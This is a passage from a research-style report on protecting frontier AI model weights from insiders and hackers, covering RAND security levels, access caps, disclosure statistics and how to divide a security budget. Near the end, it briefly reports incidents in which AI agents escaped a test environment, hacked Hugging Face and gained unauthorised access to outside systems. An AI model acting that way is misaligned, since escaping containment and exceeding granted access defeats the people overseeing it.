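SL3 covers insiders and crime syndicates together because defending against each costs about the same. The measures needed overlap only partly, so the level includes both sets. For example, a restricted interface works against both groups, but a background check doesn't stop someone with a stolen password.

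The experts agree that insiders are a significant risk, but that risk includes more than the insiders discussed here. RAND says the threat spans many of its categories, and that a large part of insider risk comes from people who mean no harm, such as an employee who falls for a trick or misconfigures a server. An expert worried mainly about careless staff could have agreed without believing that many employees would knowingly help a thief.

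RAND also advises against concentrating on one kind of attack. It treats each category of attack as a separate path to the weights, and warns that extra investment against one does not make up for a gap in another.

### Insider controls at each level

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The table shows the main additions that affect insiders.

| Level | Access to the weights | Checks on people | Checks on actions |
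|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Relevant groups of employees | Basic security training | A log of which account opened the weights, and when |
| SL2 | Relevant employees, including the full development team | Regular training and practice attacks | Logs that nobody can edit |
| SL3 | Restricted interfaces, with caps on numbers | Background checks and repeated screening | At least two approvals for changes to sensitive code |
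| SL4 | Special hardware between the weights and the outside world | A two-tier insider programme and integrity tests | A 24-hour wait before changes to the code that reaches the weights |
| SL5 | Isolated networks or sealed hardware | Protection for people whom attackers might threaten | Nobody works with the system alone |

The largest change for insiders comes at SL3, which introduces the restricted interfaces described earlier. For example, researchers who want to train the model further could send in data and receive the results without seeing the weights.

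Such an interface is hard to design. Someone could repeatedly call a seemingly harmless function that returns one weight at a time until they had the whole model. Letting researchers choose any measure of the model's error, a normal part of training, can also leak the weights.

Some work needs more freedom, so RAND caps the number of people who can do it. Up to 100 may run any code on the weights, with a limit on what they take out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. If the three groups didn't overlap, 170 people would have special access. The cap of 100 is somewhat inconsistent with the study's suggestion elsewhere that only about 50 accounts should get an output quota.

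At SL3, permissions expire unless somebody renews them. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and the lab must ensure that no emergency override or forgotten tool lets anyone bypass this approval. Security staff also review sensitive actions before they take effect, which may cause significant delays.

The SL3 insider programme begins with background checks on every employee. People with access to the weights or other sensitive systems undergo extensive screening every six months. The lab tells staff that it monitors their use of the weights, and teaches them what to report and to whom. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking material out, which found that in almost 40% of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

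That figure is lower than one would expect from Nevo's remark that some of the people around a disloyal employee usually suspect them. Colleagues might have had suspicions that the researchers never heard about, and convicted employees may differ from those who were never caught. Still, a lab that relies on colleagues to spot disloyal employees should probably plan for nobody noticing in more than half of cases.

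SL3 also requires the lab to test its defenses against insiders by giving employee credentials to a skilled outside team, which then tries to reach the weights. Some labs might also leave a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee should open, so that any access sets off an alarm, but many experts thought such traps were ineffective.

At SL4, the insider programme has two tiers. Everyone with access to the lab's internal resources follows rules like those the US government uses for classified information. People with direct access to the weights are in a programme closer to the one for people who work with American nuclear weapons, including some monitoring and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. The lab also tests employees' integrity from time to time. RAND says it isn't clear how well such tests predict who will steal, but that at least some kinds have deterred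 misconduct.

Two other SL4 measures address problems in cases described earlier. The exploit maker Trenchant put Peter Williams, who had stolen its tools, in charge of investigating the leak. An SL4 lab would tell employees how to report suspicions outside the company, for example to the FBI, if a senior person may be involved. In the Safran case, prosecutors say an IT manager warned the hackers' handler about the company's investigation. An SL4 lab would hide some of its monitoring systems from most employees, which would limit how many people could give such a warning, though a manager responsible for security might still have known about them.

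The 24-hour wait is useful against hybrid attacks. An insider could knowingly propose a harmful change while hackers used a stolen account to approve it. The wait gives the account's real owner or another colleague time to notice the change and block it.

SL4 also includes confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside protected hardware that runs only code the lab has checked in advance. Even an administrator of the machine can't read them. The experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was important, but in 2024 the versions available for AI chips didn't protect against someone who physically tampered with the chips.

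SL5 goes further and bars anyone from working with the system unless other trusted and authorised people are present. For models in everyday use, RAND proposes sealed hardware that can run and adjust a model but has no way to output the weights. There would be no way to recover a lost key, because a thief could use it too. Senior officials and staff who handle sensitive material would get bodyguards and counterintelligence support to make them harder to threaten.

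RAND said in 2024 that no lab could yet achieve SL5, its highest security level, and that it knew of no existing hardware like the sealed devices proposed to hold model weights. Even with such devices, some people would still have access. If a lab can't train a model inside them, someone on the isolated network has to load the finished weights, and supervision is the main protection against the people who do this.

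### How few people should have access

The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how many people a lab should authorise to access the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number fell sharply, for example to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. The SL3 caps fall somewhere between these positions.

Part of the disagreement may be about how far labs can trust their staff. If each of *n* people with access is disloyal with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is disloyal is

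1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

The chance that at least two are disloyal is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ − *nq*(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹

The table applies these formulas to the three caps, using the 2% from Nevo's example and an invented figure of 0.1%.

| People with access | At least one disloyal, if *q* is 2% | At least two disloyal, if *q* is 2% | At least one disloyal, if *q* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 6% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 26% | 5% |
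| 100 | 87% | 60% | 10% |

If each person has a 2% chance of being disloyal, cutting access from 100 people to 20 lowers the chance that at least one of them is disloyal from 87% to 33%. If each person's chance is 0.1%, the same cut lowers it from about 10% to 2%. Both are large relative reductions, but someone who believes the lower estimate may reasonably think that eight percentage points aren't worth slowing down 80 researchers. Nobody has published a measurement of this chance for AI labs, so these calculations can't settle whether the restriction is worthwhile.

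The third column shows why limiting the number of people with access works well with multi-party authorisation. If every copy needs two approvals, one disloyal person cannot authorise one alone. With 20 people and a 2% chance that each is disloyal, the chance that at least two are is only 6%, and those two would still have to find each other. The real protection is weaker, because a thief could trick the second approver or use a stolen account.

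If an intelligence service learns who the 20 people in a very small group are, it knows whom to approach. But a lab can screen and protect 20 people far more thoroughly than 100, so the smaller group seems safer on balance, as long as the lab keeps its membership secret.

RAND argues that better interfaces make the choice easier. If hundreds of researchers can use a model without being able to copy it, the lab doesn't have to count them all among the people it trusts with the weights. The two camps may then disagree less than they appear to, since one could be counting everyone who works with the model and the other only those who could take it. Researchers whose tools still need full access remain the hard cases.

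### When the secret is an idea

Insiders matter more in the framework for algorithmic insights that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in July 2026. Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how that make AI models better or cheaper. The framework lists 44 attack methods and defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. It builds on the levels for weights without replacing them. A lab might protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights only at the second.

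The scores for human intelligence differ most. In 2024 the experts gave amateurs and lone professionals almost no chance of recruiting an insider to help steal weights. In the new study, they rated human-intelligence threats, along with weaknesses in a lab's staff and procedures, as highly feasible for every class, including amateurs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of employees who reveal too much in casual conversation at a conference or social event. Amateurs can overhear these conversations even if they could never bribe an engineer.

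Those talkative employees are not insiders as defined here, so the new scores are not evidence that amateurs can recruit disloyal staff. The scoring method also differs from the 2024 one. At a workshop in May 2025, twenty experts, ten in person and ten remote, rated each attack method as feasible or not, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score mainly shows that many experts called the attack method feasible. Readers can't treat it as an 80% chance of success, as they could a 5 in 2024.

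A lab can protect weights mainly by reducing the number of copies and controlling the interface to each one. An insight may exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories at once, so the new framework relies mainly on compartmentalisation, or dividing information, staff and systems so that few people know the whole. Compartmentalisation becomes stricter from ISL2 to ISL5, and a formal insider programme begins at ISL3, the same level as for weights.

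Restrictions on ordinary staff are heavier at the top levels, ISL4 and ISL5, where a lab may have to vet people to government standards and limit researchers' travel and communication. Protecting ideas affects how everyone talks to their colleagues, whereas a lab can protect weights by concentrating on the people and machines that handle one set of files.

### What companies have said about insiders

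Companies describe their protection against insiders in much less detail. In October 2023 OpenAI said it was "continuing to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for the weights of unreleased models, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Outsiders can't easily check a promise to invest. OpenAI said more specifically that it didn't distribute such weights beyond itself and its partner Microsoft, so its possible insiders then included any Microsoft staff who could reach the weights. Under RAND's SL4, third parties would never have that access.

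Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links a model's security requirements to the harm the model could do, and it specifies which insiders the company tries to stop. In early 2025, the policy's ASL-3 standard (AI Safety Level 3) was meant to protect weights from criminal groups, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees, among others. It did not cover states that specifically targeted Anthropic, even if they did so by compromising an insider.

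In May 2025, about a week before it announced ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude "sophisticated insiders". This was its term for people who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. The standard still covered employees without that access. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but the argument over this change applies to any standard that leaves out some insiders.

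Anthropic presented the change as minor, but Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected to lowering a requirement just before the company had to meet it. He also pointed out that Anthropic hadn't said how many employees could get the access in question. The change was small if only a handful could, but if most of the technical staff could, the standard no longer covered most of the people best able to steal the weights.

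Greenblatt also doubted that a lab could make this exception and still be well protected against organised criminals, who often break in by taking over an employee's account. He argues persuasively that hackers who take over an exempted employee's account can do whatever that employee can do, so unless the lab can tell them apart, it is no better defended against the hackers than against the employee.

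## What the public record can and cannot show

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research by an international group of experts, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. A lab therefore cannot compare past thefts by insiders and by hackers to decide which to worry about more. The finding evidently excludes the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, which probably came from people with authorised copies.

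News reports up to early December 2026 don't seem to include a confirmed theft either, although they describe plenty of other spying. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation based on court records and more than 20 interviews. The investigation found that foreign spies were targeting AI companies more often and more aggressively, and that the threat came from Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as well as China.

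Some reports of stolen AI describe distillation, which means training an imitation on a model's answers and doesn't require the weights. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three American agencies accused six China-based firms in September of using it to copy abilities from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Counting these campaigns as thefts of weights would exaggerate how often outsiders succeed.

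### What zero cases implies

Suppose five labs have each held weights worth stealing for four years, which makes 20 lab-years. Let *p* be the chance of a theft at one lab in one year, and *c* the chance that a theft becomes public. If the lab-years are independent, the chance of seeing no public cases is (1 − *cp*)²⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = (1 − 0.05^(1/20)) / *c*

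If every theft becomes public, the upper bound on the theft rate is about 14% a year per lab. At that rate, the five labs would have nearly three thefts in four years on average, with a 5% chance of none. If only one theft in five becomes public, the upper bound rises to about 70%.

Recent years without a public case are also weaker evidence, because a theft can take a long time to become public. If that usually takes two years, the last two years provide almost no evidence, and only ten lab-years remain. The table shows the bound in both situations.

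| Chance that a theft becomes public | Bound with 20 lab-years | Bound with 10 lab-years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14% | 26% |
| 50% | 28% | 52% |
| 20% | 70% | None |
| 2% | None | None |

"None" means that even if one theft occurred at every lab every year, the chance that no case became public would be above 5%. With 20 lab-years, this is true when fewer than about one theft in seven becomes public.

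The lack of public cases therefore does little to distinguish a fairly safe industry from a very unsafe one. If every theft became public, 20 lab-years without a case would be about 58 times as likely with a 2% annual chance of theft per lab as with a 20% chance. If only one in five thefts became public, it would be about twice as likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers, so the lack of public cases is not proof of good defences.

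None of these bounds separates insiders from hackers. If thefts by one route are less likely to become public, the lack of known cases is weaker evidence against that route. For example, if one in five insider thefts became public but only one in fifty hacks did, the 20 lab-years would limit the chance of an insider theft to 70% a year and set no limit on the chance of a hack.

### From a theft to a public case

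Before the public hears of a theft, somebody has to notice it, investigators usually have to work out who did it, and the company, a government, a prosecutor or a journalist has to disclose it. Moderate differences between insiders and hackers at each step can multiply into a large difference in how often their thefts become public, as in this invented example.

| Step | Insider | Hackers |
|---|---|---|
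| Somebody notices the theft | 50% | 20% |
| Investigators identify the thief | 80% | 50% |
| Somebody makes it public | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of a public case | 20% | 2% |

At these rates, ten public cases of each kind would imply about 50 insider thefts and 500 hacks, and swapping the rates would swap the totals. Nobody can rank the routes from public cases without separate evidence about how many cases of each kind stay hidden.

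### Thefts that nobody notices or can explain

A lab can easily miss a theft of weights, because it still has its own copy. A thief who publishes the model or sells access to it may reveal the theft, but a state that uses the model only for its own secret research may not. According to RAND, most hacking groups that stay in a network long-term go undiscovered for years. Insiders can also go unnoticed, as Ding did at Google for 19 months. These examples come only from discovered cases, so they can't settle which route is easier to hide.

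Even when a company notices an attack, it may not know who was responsible. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced in July 2026 that an autonomous system of AI agents had hacked it. Its co-founder Clement Delangue suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated. The following week OpenAI said that its own models had escaped a test environment and carried out the attack, the kind of admission a foreign intelligence service would be unlikely to make.

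The route can be equally hard to establish. The Storm-0558 case is generally counted as a hack, even though Microsoft never found out how the group completed the first step, obtaining the signing key it used.

An arrest doesn't always reveal who, if anyone, a suspect was working for. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the former OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room, has pleaded not guilty. According to Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google*, an Italian summary of the New York Times investigation, prosecutors said they had no evidence that he acted for a foreign government. A researcher compiling cases of state espionage would have to decide whether to include his.

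### Cases that companies and governments keep quiet

Companies have reasons not to announce a theft, and the law often doesn't require them to. Many breach laws require a company to notify people whose personal data has been stolen, but model weights aren't customer records. OpenAI kept quiet about the 2023 intrusion into its forum partly because the hacker had taken no data about users or partners. American securities rules require listed companies to disclose cyber incidents that matter to investors, but unlisted labs have no such duty. The public may therefore be more likely to hear about stolen customer data than about stolen model weights.

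Companies and investigators may have other reasons to keep an insider case private. A company may lack proof that the employee meant to steal, or may prefer a quiet dismissal to a trial that would expose its secrets and mistakes. If the employee works for a foreign intelligence service, investigators may want to watch them to learn who else is involved.

Failed attempts at recruitment are even less likely to reach a court. Key4biz describes a woman who approached an engineer from Google's AI division in a New York gym, saying she came from a town near his and shared his interest in climbing. He declined dinner, met her again near his hotel the next day, and reported it. Google's security team later told him she was very probably a spy. A team member said suspected attempts to seduce or befriend staff for information had nearly doubled in a year, with many aimed at the AI division. Some of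 that increase may be due to better reporting, since labs now warn staff about such approaches.

Experts told RAND that most attacks by highly resourced states never become public, which is a strong reason to think that counts of known hacks are too low. But that doesn't show that hacks outnumber insider thefts, since Nevo thinks human spying is even better hidden.

Official totals are also hard to use. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency identified about 2,900 cases in the 2025 fiscal year in which foreigners sought sensitive information or technology from companies and universities with security clearances. Key4biz reports that this was about 7% more than the year before. The CSIS survey lists 224 incidents over more than two decades. The two numbers measure different things, since the agency counts attempts, many of which presumably failed. But the agency knows about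 far more activity than appears in public lists, and its total doesn't show how many of the attempts involved a willing employee.

The number of prosecutions depends partly on politics. Under President Biden, the Justice and Commerce departments set up a strike force against technology theft and export violations. It had brought criminal charges in 25 cases by the end of 2024, but the Trump administration has since disbanded it. The White House says counterintelligence arrests rose 42% in 2025. Either change could alter the number of public insider cases even if insiders steal just as often as before.

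Prosecution makes ordinary insiders more visible in the public record than state hackers, as in the Chinese cases. But a recruited employee whom nobody suspects may be better hidden than any hacker.

### What can replace a count

Without confirmed thefts of frontier model weights to study, people who compare the routes use other kinds of evidence, such as cases from other industries. These cases show how people steal valuable files, and there are enough of them to compare. But they too include only thefts that were detected and made public, and few of the stolen files were as large or as closely held as a frontier model.

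Expert judgement can draw on cases that never became public. RAND's experts agreed much more about attackers up to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, the state attackers, for whom the public evidence is thinnest. RAND also disregarded claims that known cases directly contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attackers couldn't use a method it had already used several times. This was reasonable, since a single known attack can prove that a method is feasible. But it could only raise the scores, because the lack of a known attack can't prove that a method is infeasible.

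Some expert opinions come from people who sell protection. In Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, Randy Watt, whose firm assesses companies' security, said after Alfozan's arrest, "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there." Taken literally, his remark means that companies catch about one spy in seven. He may be right that most go undetected, but the article gives no basis for his figure.

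Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, quotes the chief executive of Strider, a company that sells intelligence on such threats, as saying that Big Tech is a target "in the same way" as countries. The labs' hiring from the intelligence services is better evidence of concern, because it costs them money. But former intelligence officers can help counter both hackers and people who recruit insiders, so the hiring doesn't show which the labs fear more.

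The most useful substitute is probably a red-team test, in which a company pays skilled people to attack it. If the testers are allowed to go all the way to the weights, they can measure the chance of each step in the four-step formula (access, reading the file, moving it out and having enough time). The company can run the test from outside and then again with an employee's login, which makes the two routes easier to compare.

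But a test can't measure how often real attackers try. It also can't measure how many employees would accept a bribe, because testers can't ethically blackmail staff or spend a year befriending them. At best, they can learn what an employee could do after agreeing to help. A small number of tests also leaves a lot of uncertainty. By the same formula as before, ten failed attacks would still be compatible with a success rate of up to 26% per attack.

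Labs may publish only flattering results, and red-team companies benefit from finding weaknesses. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) discloses that three of its twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells red-team tests to frontier labs. The paper also recommends developing standards for top-tier tests. RAND told the independent reviewers about this conflict and asked them to look for any bias it had caused. That is a good safeguard, but readers should still keep the conflict in mind.

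Classified information could help most in estimating how often states try each route. Officials can see intercepted messages and reports from their own spies, and may learn of a theft that the lab never noticed. But an agency that intercepts communications will probably see more hacking, while one that investigates spies will probably see more attempts to recruit insiders. Agencies may also emphasise the threat that supports their budget or policy, and outsiders can't check what they leave out.

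Agencies may also have large gaps in what they know. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies hadn't kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). If the former officials are right, even someone with access to every classified file might not be able to rank the routes confidently.

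### Data that would separate the routes

Labs could provide much better evidence by reporting incidents confidentially and answering the same questions about each one.

| What the lab reports | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Whether anyone with authorised access knowingly helped | Whether the incident was a purely remote intrusion |
| Who gained the first access, and who moved the data | How to count attacks that combine both routes |
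| How far the attacker got | The chance of success at each step |
| How and when the lab found out | How many similar attacks it may have missed |
| How many people and accounts could reach the weights | Whether differences between labs are due to the number of people with access |

Reports would need to include failed attacks and approaches to staff, because successful thefts alone would take too long to accumulate. Even ten thefts would be too few, since if hackers and insiders were equally common, a split of seven to three or wider, in either direction, would still occur about a third of the time.

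Gekker and colleagues argue that existing channels for sharing information about cyberattacks weren't designed for AI incidents, and that one organisation often doesn't hear about another's problem until it recurs. Experts at their workshop ranked better sharing second in importance among all the priorities considered. The paper proposes common definitions, reports of near misses and a curated collection of incidents. It also suggests legal protection for companies that report in good faith, since they may worry about liability or competition law.

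No public body seems to collect the full set of data yet, and no law seems to require it. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. But a theft of weights counts in its own right only if it results in death or injury, so a lab might not have to report a theft that caused neither. The law doesn't require reports to say whether an insider helped, and the office's annual summaries don't begin until 2027.

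Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to report serious security breaches, including exfiltration of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days. The reports should explain the cause, which could reveal whether an insider or a hacker was responsible. But signing is voluntary, and the code has no shared rule for telling the two apart.

*AI #179 Part 2*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the FRONTIER Act, a US bill, as a national version of California's SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act, including their incident reports. The bill would permanently override state laws, and thezvi worries that nobody could enforce the rules if the responsible federal official chose not to. The definition of an incident matters at least as much for comparing insiders with hackers, because a national law that copied California's definition would miss the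 same quiet thefts.

The federal government's AI Action Plan also proposes a centre for sharing information about threats to AI security. *AI Integrity* (2026) points out that the plan is aimed at critical industries that use AI, not the companies that develop frontier models, and recommends a centre that includes developers and data-centre operators. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, already helps some labs coordinate, but Gekker and colleagues find gaps in its membership and in how much detail the labs share about security.

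Even a good reporting system would record only the attacks that labs notice. A lab could help correct for this by running red-team tests without warning its security staff. Suppose the staff caught six of ten simulated insiders but only two of ten simulated hackers, and in the same period caught three real attackers of each kind. The lab's best estimate would be about five real insiders and fifteen real groups of hackers in total. That estimate would be very rough with so few tests, and the best state hackers might be harder to catch than the testers. But the lab would at least have measured how much it misses on each route.

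## Dividing a security budget between insiders and hackers

Labs have to divide their security budgets now, although nobody has good data on whether insiders or hackers are more likely to steal model weights. The right division depends partly on whether attackers can switch from one route to the other. A disgruntled researcher acting alone can't do the work of a team of hackers, and most criminal hackers have nobody who can recruit an engineer. A leading state can hack or recruit, and will probably do whichever is easier.

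### Attackers who keep to one route

If attackers can't switch, a lab should spend each dollar where it cuts risk most, until the next dollar would cut risk equally on both routes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has a 10% chance each year of losing its weights to an insider and a 30% chance of losing them to remote hackers. It has ten units of money, and every five units spent on one route halve that route's risk. If the lab spends *x* units on insiders and the rest on hackers, the total risk is

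10% × 0.5^(*x*/5) + 30% × 0.5^((10 − *x*)/5)

The lab should spend roughly the first eight units entirely on defences against hackers, which lowers the risk from hackers to about 10%. The two risks are then equal, so it should split the rest evenly. In total, it spends about one unit on insiders and nine on hackers.

| How the lab spends ten units | Insider risk | Remote risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
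| Nothing spent | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| All on insiders | 2.5% | 30% | 32.5% |
| Five on each | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| All on hackers | 10% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| One on insiders, nine on hackers | 8.7% | 8.6% | 17.3% |
| All on a control that halves both risks | 2.5% | 7.5% | 10% |

The last row assumes a shared control that halves both risks for every five units spent. If each halving took eight units, the control would leave about 17%, still better than the best split. The two would be equal at about 8.3 units per halving.

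The best split is barely better than spending everything on hackers, so a small error in the division adds little risk. Misjudging which risk is larger adds much more. If insiders were the 30% risk and hackers the 10%, a lab that spent nine units on hackers would face a 29% risk, while an even split would leave 20%, as before. Of those two plans, the lopsided one does better on average only if the lab is more than about 77% sure that hackers are the larger risk. The shared control leaves 10% either way, so it especially suits a lab that doesn't know which route is likelier.

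The example adds the two risks, which counts a year with two thefts twice. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft at the start is 37%, not 40%. The example assumes that every halving costs the same, although a lab would usually start with the cheapest measures. It also assumes that all thefts do equal harm, that no attack combines the two routes, and that money spent on one route has no effect on the other.

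### An attacker who can switch

If an attacker can choose between using an insider and hacking in, the lab should first strengthen its defenses against the easier route until both are equally hard, then strengthen both together. RAND's warning that extra investment against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another applies most clearly in this case.

In the earlier example, hacking costs $12.5 million per successful theft and recruitment costs $35 million. If a defence halves the attacker's chance of success without changing the cost per attempt, the cost per success doubles. We again assume that halving the chance of success on one route takes five units of the security budget.

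| How the lab spends ten units | Hacking | Recruitment | Cheapest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent | $12.5m | $35m | $12.5m |
| All on insiders | $12.5m | $140m | $12.5m |
| Five on each | $25m | $70m | $25m |
| All on hackers | $50m | $35m | $35m |
| 1.3 on insiders, 8.7 on hackers | $42m | $42m | $42m |
| All on a shared control | $50m | $140m | $50m |

Spending the whole budget on defenses against insiders achieves nothing, because the attacker hacks instead. Spending it all on defenses against hackers is better, but once recruiting an insider becomes cheaper than hacking, any further spending is wasted.

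A shared control has less of an advantage here because half of its effect is on a route the attacker wasn't going to use. It beats the best split only if it takes less than about 5.7 units per doubling. At eight units per doubling, the lab should first close the gap by spending only on defences against hackers and then switch to the shared control, which would bring the attacker's cost to about $44 million.

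Under both rules, roughly nine-tenths of the money goes to defences against hackers in these examples, but the results can differ. If insider defences cost twice as much, a lab should spend nothing on them when it faces attackers who can't switch, but about 1.7 units when it faces an attacker who can.

### Controls that work against both routes

Many controls designed to limit disloyal staff also limit hackers, because a hacker who logs in with an employee's credentials has only that employee's access rights.

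| Control | Effect on an insider | Effect on a hacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Both routes** | | |
| Fewer people with access | Fewer people worth recruiting | Fewer accounts worth hijacking |
| Hardened interfaces | Staff can use the model but not copy it | A hijacked account can't copy it either |
| Monitoring | Can reveal unusual copying | Can reveal unusual copying |
| Multi-party authorisation | Needs a second person's approval | Needs control of a second account |
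| **Mainly insiders** | | |
| Vetting | May keep a spy out of a sensitive job | Little, since a vetted person's password still works |
| Reporting channels | Colleagues can pass on suspicions | Little, unless staff notice the intrusion |
| Counterintelligence training | Staff may recognise a recruiter | Some help against deceptive messages |
| **Mainly hackers** | | |
| Patching | Little, since the insider already has a login | Closes known ways in |
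| Searching for flaws | Some, if it finds excessive rights | Closes ways in before attackers find them |
| Isolation from the internet | Makes it harder to send data out | Removes most direct ways in and out |

The shared controls don't stop every hacker. A hacker who exploits a flaw in the storage servers, or forges login tokens as Storm-0558 did at Microsoft, may not need any employee's account. Reducing the number of people with access would do little against these attacks, although monitoring might still reveal the transfer of the weights.

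Expert rankings give some support to spending on shared controls. Gekker and colleagues asked experts to rank priorities for AI security in general. Confidential computing came fourth for importance, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights came eighth. Both would hinder insiders as well as hackers. Better background checks came tenth for cost-effectiveness and weren't among the ten most important priorities. But the experts were considering much more than theft of weights, so a lab can't use the ranking to decide how to divide its budget.

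### What labs have done

Labs seem to have had a lot of basic security work to do in June 2024. The Washington Times (2024) reported on an investigation by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies. Gladstone's chief executive described lab staff taking their laptops to Starbucks to work on models. His colleague told of a security official who wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's work. That was poor reasoning, since a spy agency doesn't need to publish what it steals. However, the colleague's account was second-hand, and Gladstone didn't name the lab.

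The same month, Google and OpenAI were screening staff and applicants more strictly for fear of foreign spying, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*, citing the Financial Times.

In 2025 OpenAI worked on defences against both insiders and hackers. Its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) invited research proposals on patching, detecting intruders and protecting AI agents, among other subjects. None of the five priority areas was mainly about disloyal staff, but this was a grant programme for outsiders, not the company's own security budget. By July, OpenAI had installed fingerprint scanners and reduced the number of employees who could see sensitive projects, a practice it called "information tenting". OpenAI's computers also needed approval for outside connections, according to Wilkins in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint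 Scanners and Airgapped Systems*.

Labs moved many more people to security work in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers in April. They joined security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), so not all of them were protecting weights. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes the move as temporary. Anthropic also cut the number of staff with permanent access to systems that hold weights, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and expanded its monitoring. The access cuts and the monitoring guard against both insiders and hackers, and the traffic block should make it harder for either to get data out.

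At OpenAI, the senior product executive Thibault Sottiaux took charge of securing internal systems. An unnamed source in the NDTV story said he reassigned a quarter of the production engineers in August. Three other people told the reporters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, even after employees modified them. OpenAI says it now reviews them regularly.

OpenAI also uses its own AI models for defence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that the models are the first to handle almost all security alerts, and that they search for flaws, excessive permissions and unintended connections between systems. In early November OpenAI announced another "internal security sprint" and more than quadrupled its rewards for critical flaws, according to a post reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată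 ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. An exceptional finding can now earn up to $172,000, more than the broker Crowdfense advertises for a firewall exploit. Some researchers who might have sold a flaw to a broker may therefore now have a reason to report it.

The best-documented spending against insider threats is OpenAI's staff training. Mint reports that, besides warning about recruiters, the company tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case a spy has recruited the cleaners. These habits protect plans and research ideas more than weights. They also cost little compared with reassigning a quarter of a company's production engineers.

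Labs made many of these changes to contain their own AI agents, so the changes don't show which thief the labs consider likelier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) opens with incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. OpenAI cut its training clusters off from the internet after its agents hacked Hugging Face, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of its strongest models trying to break out. A cluster that an AI agent can't send data out of is also harder for a human thief to steal from. Neither lab seems to have published how it divides its security budget.

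Some defences also take years, whatever a lab spends. Gekker and colleagues estimate that labs could reach RAND's third security level in about a year and the fourth in two to three years with private money. They expect the fifth, meant to stop the most capable states, to take at least five years and need government support.

### Government help with vetting

Vetting is one of the areas where labs most plausibly need government support. Commercial background checks typically cover only criminal records and past jobs. Government investigators can also examine a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use and mental health treatment, and in some cases use a polygraph. Gekker and colleagues suggest either extending security clearances to AI researchers in sensitive jobs or using parts of the process, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance.

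They cite North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get American IT jobs, which better identity checks might have prevented. They also cite Linwei Ding, but a check when Google hired him in 2019 would probably have found nothing, since the uploads that prosecutors described began in 2022. His case better supports their other proposal, to repeat the checks periodically and whenever someone's access changes significantly. Even government vetting has limits, since Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes both spied for other countries while working in sensitive US government jobs.

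In June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and intelligence officials to form security partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one possible form of help, along with sharing intelligence about threats and running joint red-team exercises. The memorandum doesn't require agencies to include vetting.

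Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published in July 2026, proposes matching security checks to the harm each person could do. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and government watch lists. People who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about foreign contacts. The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face the most rigorous and continuous vetting.

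State law complicates vetting job candidates. Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must tell the candidate, get written permission, and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because companies shouldn't show candidates a counterintelligence assessment.

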